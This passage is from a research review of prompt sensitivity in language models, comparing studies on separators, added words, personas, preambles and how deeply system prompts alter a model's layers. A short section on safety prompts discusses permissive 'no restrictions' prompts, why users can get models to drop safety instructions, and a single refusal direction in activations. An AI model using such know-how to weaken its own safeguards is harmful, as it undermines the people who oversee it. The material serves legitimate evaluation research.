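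The prompt term is also an upper bound. Romanou and colleagues ran each question only once per prompt, so the term includes any random variation between runs. They assume that this variation is negligible, but the size of their result gives some reason to doubt that. If a model averages 75% on a benchmark and prompts account for half of the variance, its answers under two prompts will differ in correctness on about 19% of questions on average. Yet 12 of the 15 changes moved Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by less than 2 points. Either many flips cancel out, as in the invented table, or some of them would have happened with no change to the prompt.

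Romanou and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. A harsher set of changes would raise every brittleness score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same set. The method also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

Another weakness of the headline losses is that each measures the fall to the worst version in its group. The worst of three noisy results will usually lie below the starting accuracy even if none of the changes has any real effect. This could explain Qwen3-8B's loss of 0.95 points under augmentation, but Llama 3.1 8B's loss is too large to explain this way.

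### How often a single change reorders the models

Because the models respond differently, the changes also affect their ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each change, and a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. They also computed rank correlations, which equal 1 when the order stays the same. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94. Without worked examples, the average correlation was 0.82 for the persona, about what three such swaps would give, 0.67 for quotation marks, and 0.63 for line breaks, the lowest of all the changes.

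The ranking of the models is more stable when based on average accuracy over all six benchmarks. Without worked examples, 6 of the 15 changes alter this ranking, and the persona is not one of them. Four of the six only swap Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which start less than 2 points apart. The other two are quotation marks, which move Qwen3-8B below Qwen3-4B, and padding with spaces, which moves Qwen3-8B above Qwen3-32B.

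Some of the reordering on single benchmarks is probably due to chance. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so two models of nearly equal ability could easily swap ranks. A second run with the unchanged prompt would show how often this happens, but Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once.

### Adding one word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller change in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, adding one word to the end of each of 900 questions drawn equally from ARC-Easy (simpler school science), GSM8K and MMLU. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("giraffe") or rude, with three levels of rudeness. Seven models had to answer in a single token, always the most probable one, so random sampling did not affect the open models' answers.

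Two of the seven models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are close in size. Shimgekar and colleagues report each change as a percentage of the starting accuracy, which makes it look larger. For example, Llama's accuracy fell from 28.7% to 24.6% with polite words, which they report as a 14.15% loss. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Added word | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
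| Polite | −4.1 | −1.6 |
| Random | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| Mildly rude | −0.9 | −4.1 |
| Insulting | −2.4 | −1.5 |
| Profane | −2.6 | −3.1 |

Most of these losses are statistically significant within each model, but that does not make the difference between the models significant. The gap between them is 2.5 points for polite words (standard error 1.2) and 3.2 points for mildly rude words (standard error 1.3), with the standard errors calculated from the published tests. Each gap is just over two standard errors, and these are the two largest of five comparisons, so chance could plausibly explain them. The gaps are also in opposite directions, with Llama more sensitive to polite words and Qwen to mildly rude ones.

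The smaller models differ more clearly. Mildly rude words lowered Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 8.5 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B's by only 1.6, a gap of more than four standard errors.

Shimgekar and colleagues also put rude words before the question, where a preamble would go. Profanity lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 20% of its starting value (about 7 points) and Llama 3 8B's by 9% (between 2 and 3 points). Mildly rude words raised Llama's accuracy by 9% and lowered Qwen's by 2%. They reported no significance tests for this position, and no results for polite or random words there.

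The one-token limit probably exaggerates all these effects. When the models could answer freely, Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy rose to 39.1% and none of the added words changed it significantly. Random words still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by a significant 3.9 points, compared with 0.8 points for Llama, but the difference between these drops is less than two standard errors.

### Changing one character between examples

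Much larger differences appear when a tester changes the character that separates worked examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the examples and the question in the user's message and tried 30 separators, including a line break, a comma and an exclamation mark. These were the spreads, in percentage points, for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

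| | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.31 | 5.81 | 29.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.97 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.37 | 10.49 | 16.38 |

(For Qwen on MMLU, the study's summary gives a spread of 23.49, but its full results include a lower score, 40.05% with a dollar sign.)

The ranking of these models by fragility depends on the benchmark, even for one kind of change. Llama has the smallest spread of the three on MMLU and the largest on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Qwen's spread is large on MMLU but only 1.80 points on ARC-Challenge, or about 21 of 1,172 questions.

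The same replacement can also help one model and hurt another. Changing the separator from a line break to an exclamation mark raised Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 12.6 points and Gemma's by 6.1, but lowered Llama's by 4.0. With 14,042 questions, the standard error of each difference is at most about 0.6 points, so all three effects are real in this set-up.

Su and colleagues conclude that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU results for these three models support this only if each model can use a different separator. When all three use the same one, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with five and Llama with none.

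Similar spreads can also arise in different ways. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% when a question mark separated the examples and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters, so one character accounts for nearly all of its 16-point spread. Llama scored about 51% with an exclamation mark or a line break and between 22% and 37% with the other characters. With a randomly chosen separator, Gemma would usually score near its best and Llama far below its best.

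## Are mid-tier models more fragile than small or frontier ones?

No study so far shows that mid-tier models are more fragile than both weaker and stronger ones, whether "mid-tier" refers to parameter count, position in a vendor's range or benchmark score. The smallest model in a family is often the most sensitive, but differences between families are at least as large as differences between sizes. Models that score near the middle of a benchmark can be expected to show the largest swings for statistical reasons, but which models those are depends on how hard the benchmark is.

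Only one of the studies below gave the same preamble to models from three tiers, and it used 100 questions for two of those tiers. The others changed the layout of the question, the worked examples or the instructions after the question, and none isolated the system prompt.

### Why the middle of the scale moves most

Suppose every question has a margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the right answer over the best wrong one. The model is correct when the margin is above zero. If the margins follow a normal distribution, accuracy is Φ(*m*), where *m* is the average margin in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A preamble that shifts every margin by 0.1 standard deviations changes accuracy to Φ(*m* + 0.1) or Φ(*m* − 0.1).

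Only answers with margins close to zero switch between right and wrong. A model with 50% accuracy has many more of these than a model with 97% accuracy.

Multiple choice adds a floor to accuracy, because random guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right. If the model answers at random whenever its margin is below zero, accuracy becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × Φ(*m*). The table shows how far the same shift moves accuracy in each case, using numbers invented for illustration.

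| Accuracy without the preamble | Shift, open answers (points) | Shift, four options (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 62.5% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 97% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

On questions with open answers, accuracy shifts most for models that score 50%. On questions with four options, it shifts most for models that score 62.5%, and a model close to the 25% expected from guessing has almost no room to fall further. A mid-tier model could therefore look more fragile than a frontier model just because it gets more questions wrong.

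A model can score near the top of one benchmark and in the middle of another. *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks with files of structured data, at five levels of complexity. On the easiest level, frontier models, smaller models from the same companies and open-source models all scored between 94% and 96%. On the hardest, frontier models scored 64% and open-source models 27%. In the illustration, the same shift would move every tier by about 1 point on the easiest level. On the hardest, it would move frontier models by 3.7 points and open-source models by 3.3, so frontier models would look slightly more fragile. Whether a model counts as "mid-tier" therefore depends on the benchmark's difficulty.

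In one set of results, fragility does appear to peak among mid-tier models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models on questions altered with increasing severity. The table compares their accuracy on the unaltered questions and on the most severely altered ones, and converts the loss into standard deviations of the margin.

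| | Unaltered (%) | Most severe (%) | Loss (points) | Loss (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98 | 65 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 46 | 48 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89 | 41 | 48 | 1.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72 | 41 | 31 | 0.8 |

The two middle models lose the most accuracy when the loss is measured in points, but this mid-tier peak disappears when it is measured in standard deviations, because o4-mini's margins shift as far as Gemini's. The most severe level is weak evidence about preambles because it also contains questions with impossible premises, which all four models nearly always got wrong. At the milder levels, accuracy fell only slightly and the ranking stayed the same.

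The illustration assumes that a preamble shifts every model's margins equally. Real preambles do not (the persona in *Brittlebench* hurt Llama 3.1 8B but not Qwen3-8B), but the illustration is still a useful baseline. A mid-tier model is unusually fragile only if its accuracy changes more than its starting accuracy would predict.

### Small models and commercial models both moved more

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) found that, broadly, mid-sized models were the least sensitive to prompt changes. They tested ten models that read images as well as text, using 61 prompts on multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos. In most cases the prompt came after the question and its options. Among the open-weight models, the one with 1 billion parameters was the most sensitive, and those with 7 to 38 billion were less so, apart from Molmo-7B. The two commercial models,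 GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were more sensitive than most of the open-weight ones.

However, the result for the commercial models depends heavily on a few prompts. One tells the model to act as a careless student who rushes and makes frequent mistakes. Five others ask for step-by-step reasoning or allow it. The table gives the spreads with and without these prompts for six of the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images.

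| | Accuracy, basic prompt (%) | Spread, all 61 prompts | Without the careless student | Also without the reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-1B | 50.0 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 55.9 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5 | 43.0 | 12.6 | 6.4 |

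The careless-student prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.5% to 28.3% and Gemini's from 51.5% to 20.1%, while InternVL2.5-8B's barely changed, from 62.5% to 62.1%. Gemini's score is clearly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often identified the right answer and then gave another, as the prompt instructed. A drop like this shows that a model follows instructions. InternVL's score probably held steady because the model ignored the prompt.

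The reasoning prompts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 9 to 11 points over the basic prompt, which asks for only a letter. This is a large effect, but hardly a sign of fragility to irrelevant wording. Without these six prompts, Gemini's spread is about the same as that of the two larger InternVL models, while the spread of GPT-4o, the other commercial model, is still about twice as large.

The finding about small models is more robust. The comparison includes three sizes of InternVL2.5, so it depends less on differences between developers, and the 1B model has by far the largest spread whichever prompts are included. Its lowest score, 28.7%, came from a prompt giving it the persona of a seasoned politician. With this prompt and another about stereotypes, it often copied the placeholder "$LETTER" from the prompt instead of choosing a letter. If these two prompts are excluded as well, its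 spread is still 15.6 points.

Starting accuracy does not explain these differences. In the four-option illustration, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move all six models by 2.7 to 3.0 points, but their actual spreads differ much more. Ismithdeen and colleagues suggest that the 1B model lacks the capacity to generalise across prompts and that commercial models react more because their developers train them more strictly to follow instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

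### A larger model is not always steadier

Evidence from other families is mixed. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, kept the wording of image questions fixed and changed only how the options looked. They tested 48 formats, combining four kinds of label (such as capital letters or Roman numerals), four ways of setting off the label and three separators between options. They also rotated the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a position. For V\*Bench, a test of fine detail in high-resolution images, they compared two model sizes from each of three families.

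| | Average accuracy (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.4 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 59.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 70.1 | 4.2 |

(Rosenthal and colleagues give 7.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in their text, but the lowest and highest accuracies they list, 72.65% and 81.71%, are 9.06 points apart.)

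The larger model is steadier in the Qwen family, less steady in the Gemma family and no different in the GPT-5.2 family. The two Qwen models have similar average accuracies, so a ceiling effect cannot explain why the smaller one has more than three times the spread of the larger. Accuracy may explain some of the difference between the Gemma models, because the smaller one answers only about a third of the questions correctly and its score has less room to fall.

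Testing whether mid-sized models are the most fragile takes at least three sizes per family, so two are not enough. *Brittlebench* included three sizes of Qwen3, and the middle one (8B) lost the most accuracy when the question was put in quotation marks. But this is one kind of change in one family, and in the Llama 3.1 family the persona hurt the smaller model more.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also affected in *Brittlebench*, and the largest model in the hidden-date experiment, GPT-OSS-120B, had the widest gap on GSM8K.

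### Sensitivity across eleven models

*GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether capability and sensitivity are related across five families. Eleven models were asked to write graphs (networks of nodes and links) to a specification, such as a connected 3-by-5 grid with 15 nodes. Software scored each graph on its validity, its fit to the specification and, on some tasks, its resemblance to reference graphs. The score is a quality index from 0 to 1 (multiplied by 100 here), not an accuracy.

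Each model received four kinds of prompt: the instruction alone, the instruction with three worked examples, the instruction with "Let's think step by step", and examples that included reasoning. The additions were all meant to help, so a large spread may mean that a model makes good use of help rather than that irrelevant wording disturbs it.

Wei and colleagues sorted the models into three tiers by quality. The two steadiest models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, were both in the middle tier, with spreads of 1.8 and 1.9 points across the four conditions. Spreads ranged from 4.8 to 7.3 points for the three models in the lowest tier (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and from 4.0 to 5.0 points for the three in the highest (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two large Qwen3.5 models).

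The middle tier contains the two steadiest models but also one of the least steady, so the apparent dip in the middle does not hold for the whole tier. Qwen3.5-35B, the least steady of the three, scored 5.2 points higher with the reasoning examples than with the instruction alone. That gain is larger than the spread of any top-tier model or of Llama 3.1 8B in the bottom tier.

Wei and colleagues also fitted a straight line relating each model's standard deviation across conditions to its average quality, using all eleven models. The slope is −0.073, so a model that scores 10 points higher has, on average, a standard deviation about 0.7 points lower. Quality accounts for 40% of the variation in sensitivity between models. Resampling the models gives a 95% interval for the slope of −0.135 to +0.002, which just includes zero.

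They report a p-value of about 0.015, which seems too low. With eleven models and an R² of 0.40, the usual t-test gives about 0.04, while a large-sample approximation would give the lower figure. The slope stayed negative whichever model they left out, so there is some evidence that more capable models are steadier on this task. But a straight line can only rise or fall, so it could not detect a peak or dip in the middle.

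The effect of the reasoning examples depended more on model family than on size. They raised quality by 5.2 points for the Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 4.0 for the one with 122 billion and 5.0 for the one with 397 billion. They lowered it by 4.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 3.8 for GPT-4o mini, and changed it by half a point or less for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Two of the three top-tier models are from the Qwen3.5 family, so any comparison of tiers is partly a comparison of families.

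Formatting errors also contribute to the variation among weaker models. When the specification combined at least four constraints, the software could not read 34% of GPT-4o mini's graphs with "Let's think step by step" and 62% with the reasoning examples. An unreadable graph gets a low score even if the model interpreted the task correctly.

### One preamble on three generations of models

The closest thing to a direct test is by Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*. He wrote a preamble for school maths problems that calls the model "a pure mathematical reasoning engine". It tells the model to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, to avoid outside common sense, to show each step and to label its final answer. He compared this with the bare question and with a simple request to think step by step, using GSM8K and three OpenAI models. These were the scores,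 in per cent:

| | GPT-4o mini (100 questions) | GPT-4o (100 questions) | GPT-5 (100 questions) | GPT-5 (1,317 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 86 | 88 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Step by step | 91 | 93 | 99 | 96.36 |
| Constraining preamble | 93 | 97 | 97 | 94.00 |
| Swing from the preamble | +7 | +9 | 0 | 0 |

The constraining preamble beats the step-by-step request on GPT-4o but loses to it on GPT-5, a pattern Khan calls a "Prompting Inversion". He argues that the rules stop GPT-4o from making unjustified assumptions but make GPT-5 read problems too literally. In one problem, a phone is "two times older" than another that is 1 year old. GPT-5 took this to mean 2 years old, as intended, with the step-by-step request, but 3 years old with the preamble.

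GPT-5 scored the same with the preamble as with the question alone, so the preamble did harm only relative to the step-by-step request. The 2.36-point gap between these two prompts on the full benchmark is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The step-by-step request may help, with the constraints canceling that benefit.

The evidence that the effect peaks at GPT-4o is much weaker. Khan ran each combination once, and GPT-4o's swing is larger than GPT-4o mini's by only two questions out of 100. Even the preamble's 4-point advantage over the step-by-step request on GPT-4o could easily be chance. If the two prompts differed on only four questions, all in favour of the preamble, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125.

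A ceiling effect explains some of the pattern. On the 100-question sample, GPT-5 made only three errors without the preamble, so it could gain at most 3 points. On the full benchmark, it made 79 errors. Halving these errors, as the preamble did for GPT-4o mini, would have added 3 points. The actual gain was zero, so something other than the ceiling probably contributed.

Khan's explanation also warrants caution. One of his examples of a failure under the step-by-step request ends in the right answer, 540 metres. In another, he marks 17 wrong as the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, although the terms rise by 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next should be 5 higher. The model he lists as GPT-5 has an identifier dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

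Khan describes GPT-4o as mid-tier, but it was an OpenAI flagship when it was released and falls between the other models mainly in capability. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that instructions that help an older model may do nothing for a newer one. It does not show that mid-tier models in a current range are more easily disturbed by irrelevant text.

### Vendor labels are a poor guide

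If "mid-tier" means the middle of a vendor's range, the most direct evidence concerns tools rather than preambles. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) gave eight models decoy tools and measured how often the models chose them. GPT-4.1, which the study labels mid-tier, was the most susceptible of the six commercially hosted models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, also mid-tier, chose decoys slightly less often (4.1%) than the frontier Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.9%). Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet were more resistant than the other models.

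The study concludes that provider and training seem to matter more than tier, but notes that eight models are too few to establish a general law. The same caution applies to prompts. A vendor's middle model may differ from its flagship in size, age and post-training, so a difference in sensitivity between them could have several causes.

### Accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties

Much of the difficulty comes from measuring sensitivity through accuracy, which has a ceiling and a floor. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for treating sensitivity and accuracy as separate properties. Its index compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its replies, regardless of whether they are right.

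Suppose that *x₁* to *x_N* are prompts with the same meaning, and that *yⱼ* is the model's reply to prompt *xⱼ*, with a length of *Lⱼ* tokens. The sensitivity for this set of prompts is

1/(*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*Lⱼ*) × |log [P(*yⱼ* | *xᵢ*) / P(*yⱼ* | *xⱼ*)]|

Each term measures how much the probability of a reply changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. Dividing by the reply's length makes short and long replies comparable. A model's index is the average over many sets of prompts.

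For example, suppose a model answers "B" to two equivalent prompts, with a probability of 90% under one and 45% under the other. Its accuracy is the same and there are no flips, but the probability has halved, so the sensitivity is log 2, or about 0.69, whether "B" is right or wrong. A model that gets nearly everything right can therefore still have a high index.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither more parameters nor instruction tuning (a form of post-training) necessarily lowers the index, while adding even one worked example almost always does. Tuning had opposite effects on two 7-billion-parameter models. On MMLU with different prompt templates, it lowered the index from 1.12 to 0.81 for Llama 2 7B but raised it from 1.22 to 1.46 for Mistral 7B. For Mistral, changing the template therefore altered the probability of a typical one-token reply by a factor of about 3.4 before tuning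 and 4.3 after.

These models are now old, and the index requires the probability of a chosen reply under a different prompt, which companies rarely make available for their commercial models. The index can also register changes too small to alter any answer. But it can help check whether a frontier model's accuracy changes little because its probabilities are steadier or only because the benchmark has become too easy. Testing whether fragility peaks in mid-tier models would require such a measure, or questions matched in difficulty to each model. It would also require the same system prompts throughout and at least three model sizes from each of several families.

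## Why does the same preamble disturb one model and not another of its size?

Differences in post-training are the most likely reason. Post-training seems to make a model less sensitive to layout and more responsive to anything that reads like an instruction, and every developer does it differently. Researchers have also found that the same system prompts change 18% of the layers in one 7-billion-parameter model and 69% in another, but the share of changed layers does not predict which models lose accuracy.

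The strongest evidence for a cause comes from altering the suspected cause and seeing whether the effect changes. The four studies discussed here include interventions on a model's internal state, but none that changed one part of a model's training and kept the rest fixed. Their explanations of why two models differ therefore rest on correlation or conjecture.

### How much of the network a system prompt changes

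A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. Each layer updates the lists from the previous layer, and the model uses the last token's final list to predict the next word.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much system prompts change these activations in 17 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general queries through each model, first with no system prompt and then with each of 20 system prompts. They compared the activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure from 0 to 1.

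Suppose that a table *X* holds one layer's activations without the system prompt, with a row for each token of the query and a column for each number in the list. A second table, *Y*, holds the activations for the same tokens with the system prompt. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is close to 1 if tokens that have similar activations in *X* also have similar activations in *Y*. With only one number per token, it equals the squared correlation between the two columns. For example, if three tokens have the values −1, 0 and 1 without the system prompt and −2, 1 and 1 with it, CKA is 3²/(2 × 6) = 0.75. Doubling every value, or adding the same amount to each, would leave CKA at 1.

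The penetration depth of a system prompt is the share of layers whose CKA, averaged over the queries, is below 0.95. To justify this threshold, Usama and Chang compared activations under identical prompts and found an average CKA of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say the threshold is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but it is about 16 below (0.047/0.003). The error matters little, because 16 standard deviations is ample and the models rank in nearly the same order at any threshold from 0.90 to 0.99.

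These are the results for the six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the layer counts worked out from the published percentages:

| | Layers below 0.95 | Penetration depth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 28 | 17.9% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 10 of 32 | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19 of 42 | 45.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 50.0% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 19 of 32 | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22 of 32 | 68.8% |

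Usama and Chang describe averaging the depths of the individual prompts, but every percentage matches a whole number of layers, so they probably averaged CKA over all 20 prompts before counting layers. With that method, a few disruptive prompts can pull a layer's average below the threshold even if most of the others hardly affect that layer.

Model family explains more of the variation than size does. Gemma 2 has almost the same depth with 2 billion parameters (46.2%) as with 9 billion, and the depth of Qwen 2.5 rises only from 17.9% at 7 billion to 20.1% at 72 billion. Size matters more in other comparisons. The smallest Qwen model has a depth of 3.6%, and the depth of Llama-based models rises from 35.7% at 3 billion parameters to 64.2% at 70 billion. Families also differ in where CKA falls most steeply, which is within the first 6% of the layers in Mistral and InternLM, and within the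 last 6% in Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and most of the Qwen models.

Usama and Chang conclude that architecture is a primary consideration for anyone who relies on system prompts. Their results do not isolate the effect of architecture, because the model families also differ in training data and post-training. For example, the system prompt turns Nemotron's extended reasoning on or off, which may make system prompts unusually influential in that model.

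Chat templates are another possible cause, and Usama and Chang acknowledge that they confound comparisons between models. If the researchers simply left out the system message, Qwen 2.5 used its default system prompt. They would then have compared each system prompt with Qwen's default instead of with no system prompt, which could partly explain the low figures for the whole Qwen family. For Gemma 2, the system prompt has to go in the user's message. The evidence that architecture or training determines penetration depth is therefore only correlational.

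### Personas change more layers than safety instructions

The 20 system prompts fall into five categories of four. The table shows the average penetration depth for each category over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and how much that depth varied between models.

| Category | Typical instruction | Average depth | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | Act as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% | 19.5 |
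| Format | Use only bullet points | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | You are a physics professor | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | You are a helpful assistant | 4.9% | 9.7 |

Most of the persona and format prompts require a different kind of reply. The Shakespearean actor prompt, for example, requires answers in iambic pentameter, and it has the greatest depth of the four personas, at 61.2%. We would expect a large change inside a network that follows such an instruction, so the change isn't a sign of fragility.

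The domain prompts are more relevant because they only assign a profession, much like the personas that lowered MMLU accuracy in the tests by Hu and colleagues. Their depth varies most between models, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average, so a professional label must change many layers in some models and very few in others. This matches the uneven effect of personas on accuracy but does not explain it.

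Safety prompts changed only slightly more layers than minimal prompts did, and the difference is not statistically significant. Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to identify a prompt's category from the activations. Its accuracy averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing, and was above 85% at every layer. They conclude that safety instructions are represented in a model's activations but don't deeply affect its processing, and that this explains why users can get models to stop following them.

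That conclusion goes too far, because CKA subtracts the column averages and so cannot detect a change that is the same for every token. A safety prompt could add the same vector to every token's activations and turn an answer into a refusal while CKA stays at 1. This is realistic, since Arditi and colleagues, whom Usama and Chang cite, found that refusal depends on a single direction in the activations.

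The same limitation affects their comparison of restrictive and permissive prompts. Telling a model that it has no restrictions produced almost the same pattern of CKA across layers as telling it to refuse harmful requests, with an average correlation of 0.997. But each CKA value compares a prompt with the baseline rather than with the other prompt, so the two prompts could shift the activations in opposite directions and still produce the same pattern.

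CKA is also insensitive to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that its drop below 1 grows with the square of the disturbance, so halving a small disturbance cuts the drop to about a quarter. On a multiple-choice question where two options are nearly tied, a disturbance too small to lower CKA noticeably could change the answer.

### Replacing the changed activations

To test whether the affected layers influence the output, Usama and Chang used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. They gave each model ten programming tasks with a system prompt. In one version, they replaced the activations in the five layers with the lowest CKA with those from a run without the system prompt. In the other, they did the same for the five layers with the highest CKA. They measured how much the share of output lines that look like code changed.

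In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most affected layers changed the output more than patching the least affected ones. In the three largest, it changed the share of code-like lines by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least affected layers. The exception was SmolLM2-1.7B, in which only one of 24 layers is below the threshold.

This intervention is evidence that, within a single model, the activations a system prompt changes most cause much of its effect on the form of the reply. But the comparison is biased towards that result, because if a layer's activations are almost the same with and without the prompt, swapping them does very little, however important the layer is. A fairer test would make equally large changes in both groups of layers. The experiment also does not explain why one model has more affected layers than another, or measure whether the code works.

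### More changed layers do not mean less accuracy

Usama and Chang found that replies vary more in models with greater penetration depth, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the 17 models. They measured variation as 1 minus the average ROUGE-L score between a model's replies under different system prompts. ROUGE-L scores the overlap between two texts by their longest shared sequence of words. Variation was 0.68 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.49 for SmolLM2. When they excluded the format prompts, the correlation fell to 0.65 but remained significant.

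Differences in wording are weak evidence of differences in accuracy. Two correct explanations can share few phrases, and a right multiple-choice answer can differ from a wrong one by a single letter. A model that adopts a persona thoroughly would score high on a measure of wording differences even if it made no additional mistakes.

Comparing these results with the persona tests by Hu and colleagues also gives no sign that penetration depth predicts lost accuracy. Mistral 7B lost the least MMLU accuracy of the five models they tested, although its depth is nearly three times that of Qwen2.5-7B, which was also among the five. The two studies used different prompts, and two models cannot establish a pattern. Still, the table of depths should not be read as a ranking of fragility.

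### Why prompts with the same meaning can give different answers

CKA describes how a layer changes but not how that change affects the probability of an answer. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) connects the two with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near a point by a straight line. The experiments varied how the prompt presents a question, without a separate system prompt, but the mathematics also applies to system prompts.

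Let *h₀* and *h₁* be a layer's activations for two prompts with the same meaning, and let *p* be the probability of the right answer. The gradient *g* is a list of numbers showing how quickly log *p* changes as each activation changes. If the two sets of activations are close together, then

log *p*(*h₁*) − log *p*(*h₀*) ≈ *g* · (*h₁* − *h₀*)

and the size of this difference is at most ‖*g*‖ × ‖*h₁* − *h₀*‖. The first factor is the steepness of the function, and the second is the distance between the activations. If either is close to zero, the prompts must give nearly the same probability. If neither is, they can give different probabilities despite having the same meaning.

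Liu and Chu calculated both factors for eleven models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 ways of presenting each question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grows from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrinks too little to offset this growth, so the upper bound rises. By contrast, an image classifier they examined moves pictures of the same kind closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

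A high upper bound allows a large change in probability but does not produce one. The actual change also depends on the angle between the gradient and the shift in activations. Here are two invented models, both of which give the right answer a probability of 60% before a preamble:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Distance between activations | 10 | 10 |
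| Upper bound on the change in log *p* | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine of the angle | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| Estimated change in log *p* | −0.1 | −1 |
| Probability with the preamble | 54% | 22% |

A preamble could move the activations of two same-sized models equally far but disturb one less because it moves them in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The models could also differ in how far their activations move, or in how sharply their answer scores change for a given movement. Or they could react equally but start with different margins between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Separating these explanations would require measuring direction, distance, steepness and starting margin in the same models.

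The comparison with the image classifier is not quite fair either. Liu and Chu scaled that network's activations to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They cannot have done so for the language models, because distances there reach 70. Activations often grow longer from layer to layer, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same.

Prompts that mean the same to a person can also make different next words likely. Some of the 12 versions end with "Answer:", so a letter would naturally come next. Others end after the last option, where a line break or an introductory phrase would be just as natural. A network that predicts the next token should represent these prompts differently. This may be why, in nearly all of the models, the way a question was presented explained more of the variation in the answer's raw score than the question itself did.

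Liu and Chu offer two kinds of evidence that the distance matters. Within each family, models with a higher average bound also have a higher PromptSensiScore, which measures how often changing the prompt for a question changes whether the model answers it correctly. This correlation is weak evidence because each family contributes only two or three models, and a straight line always fits two points.

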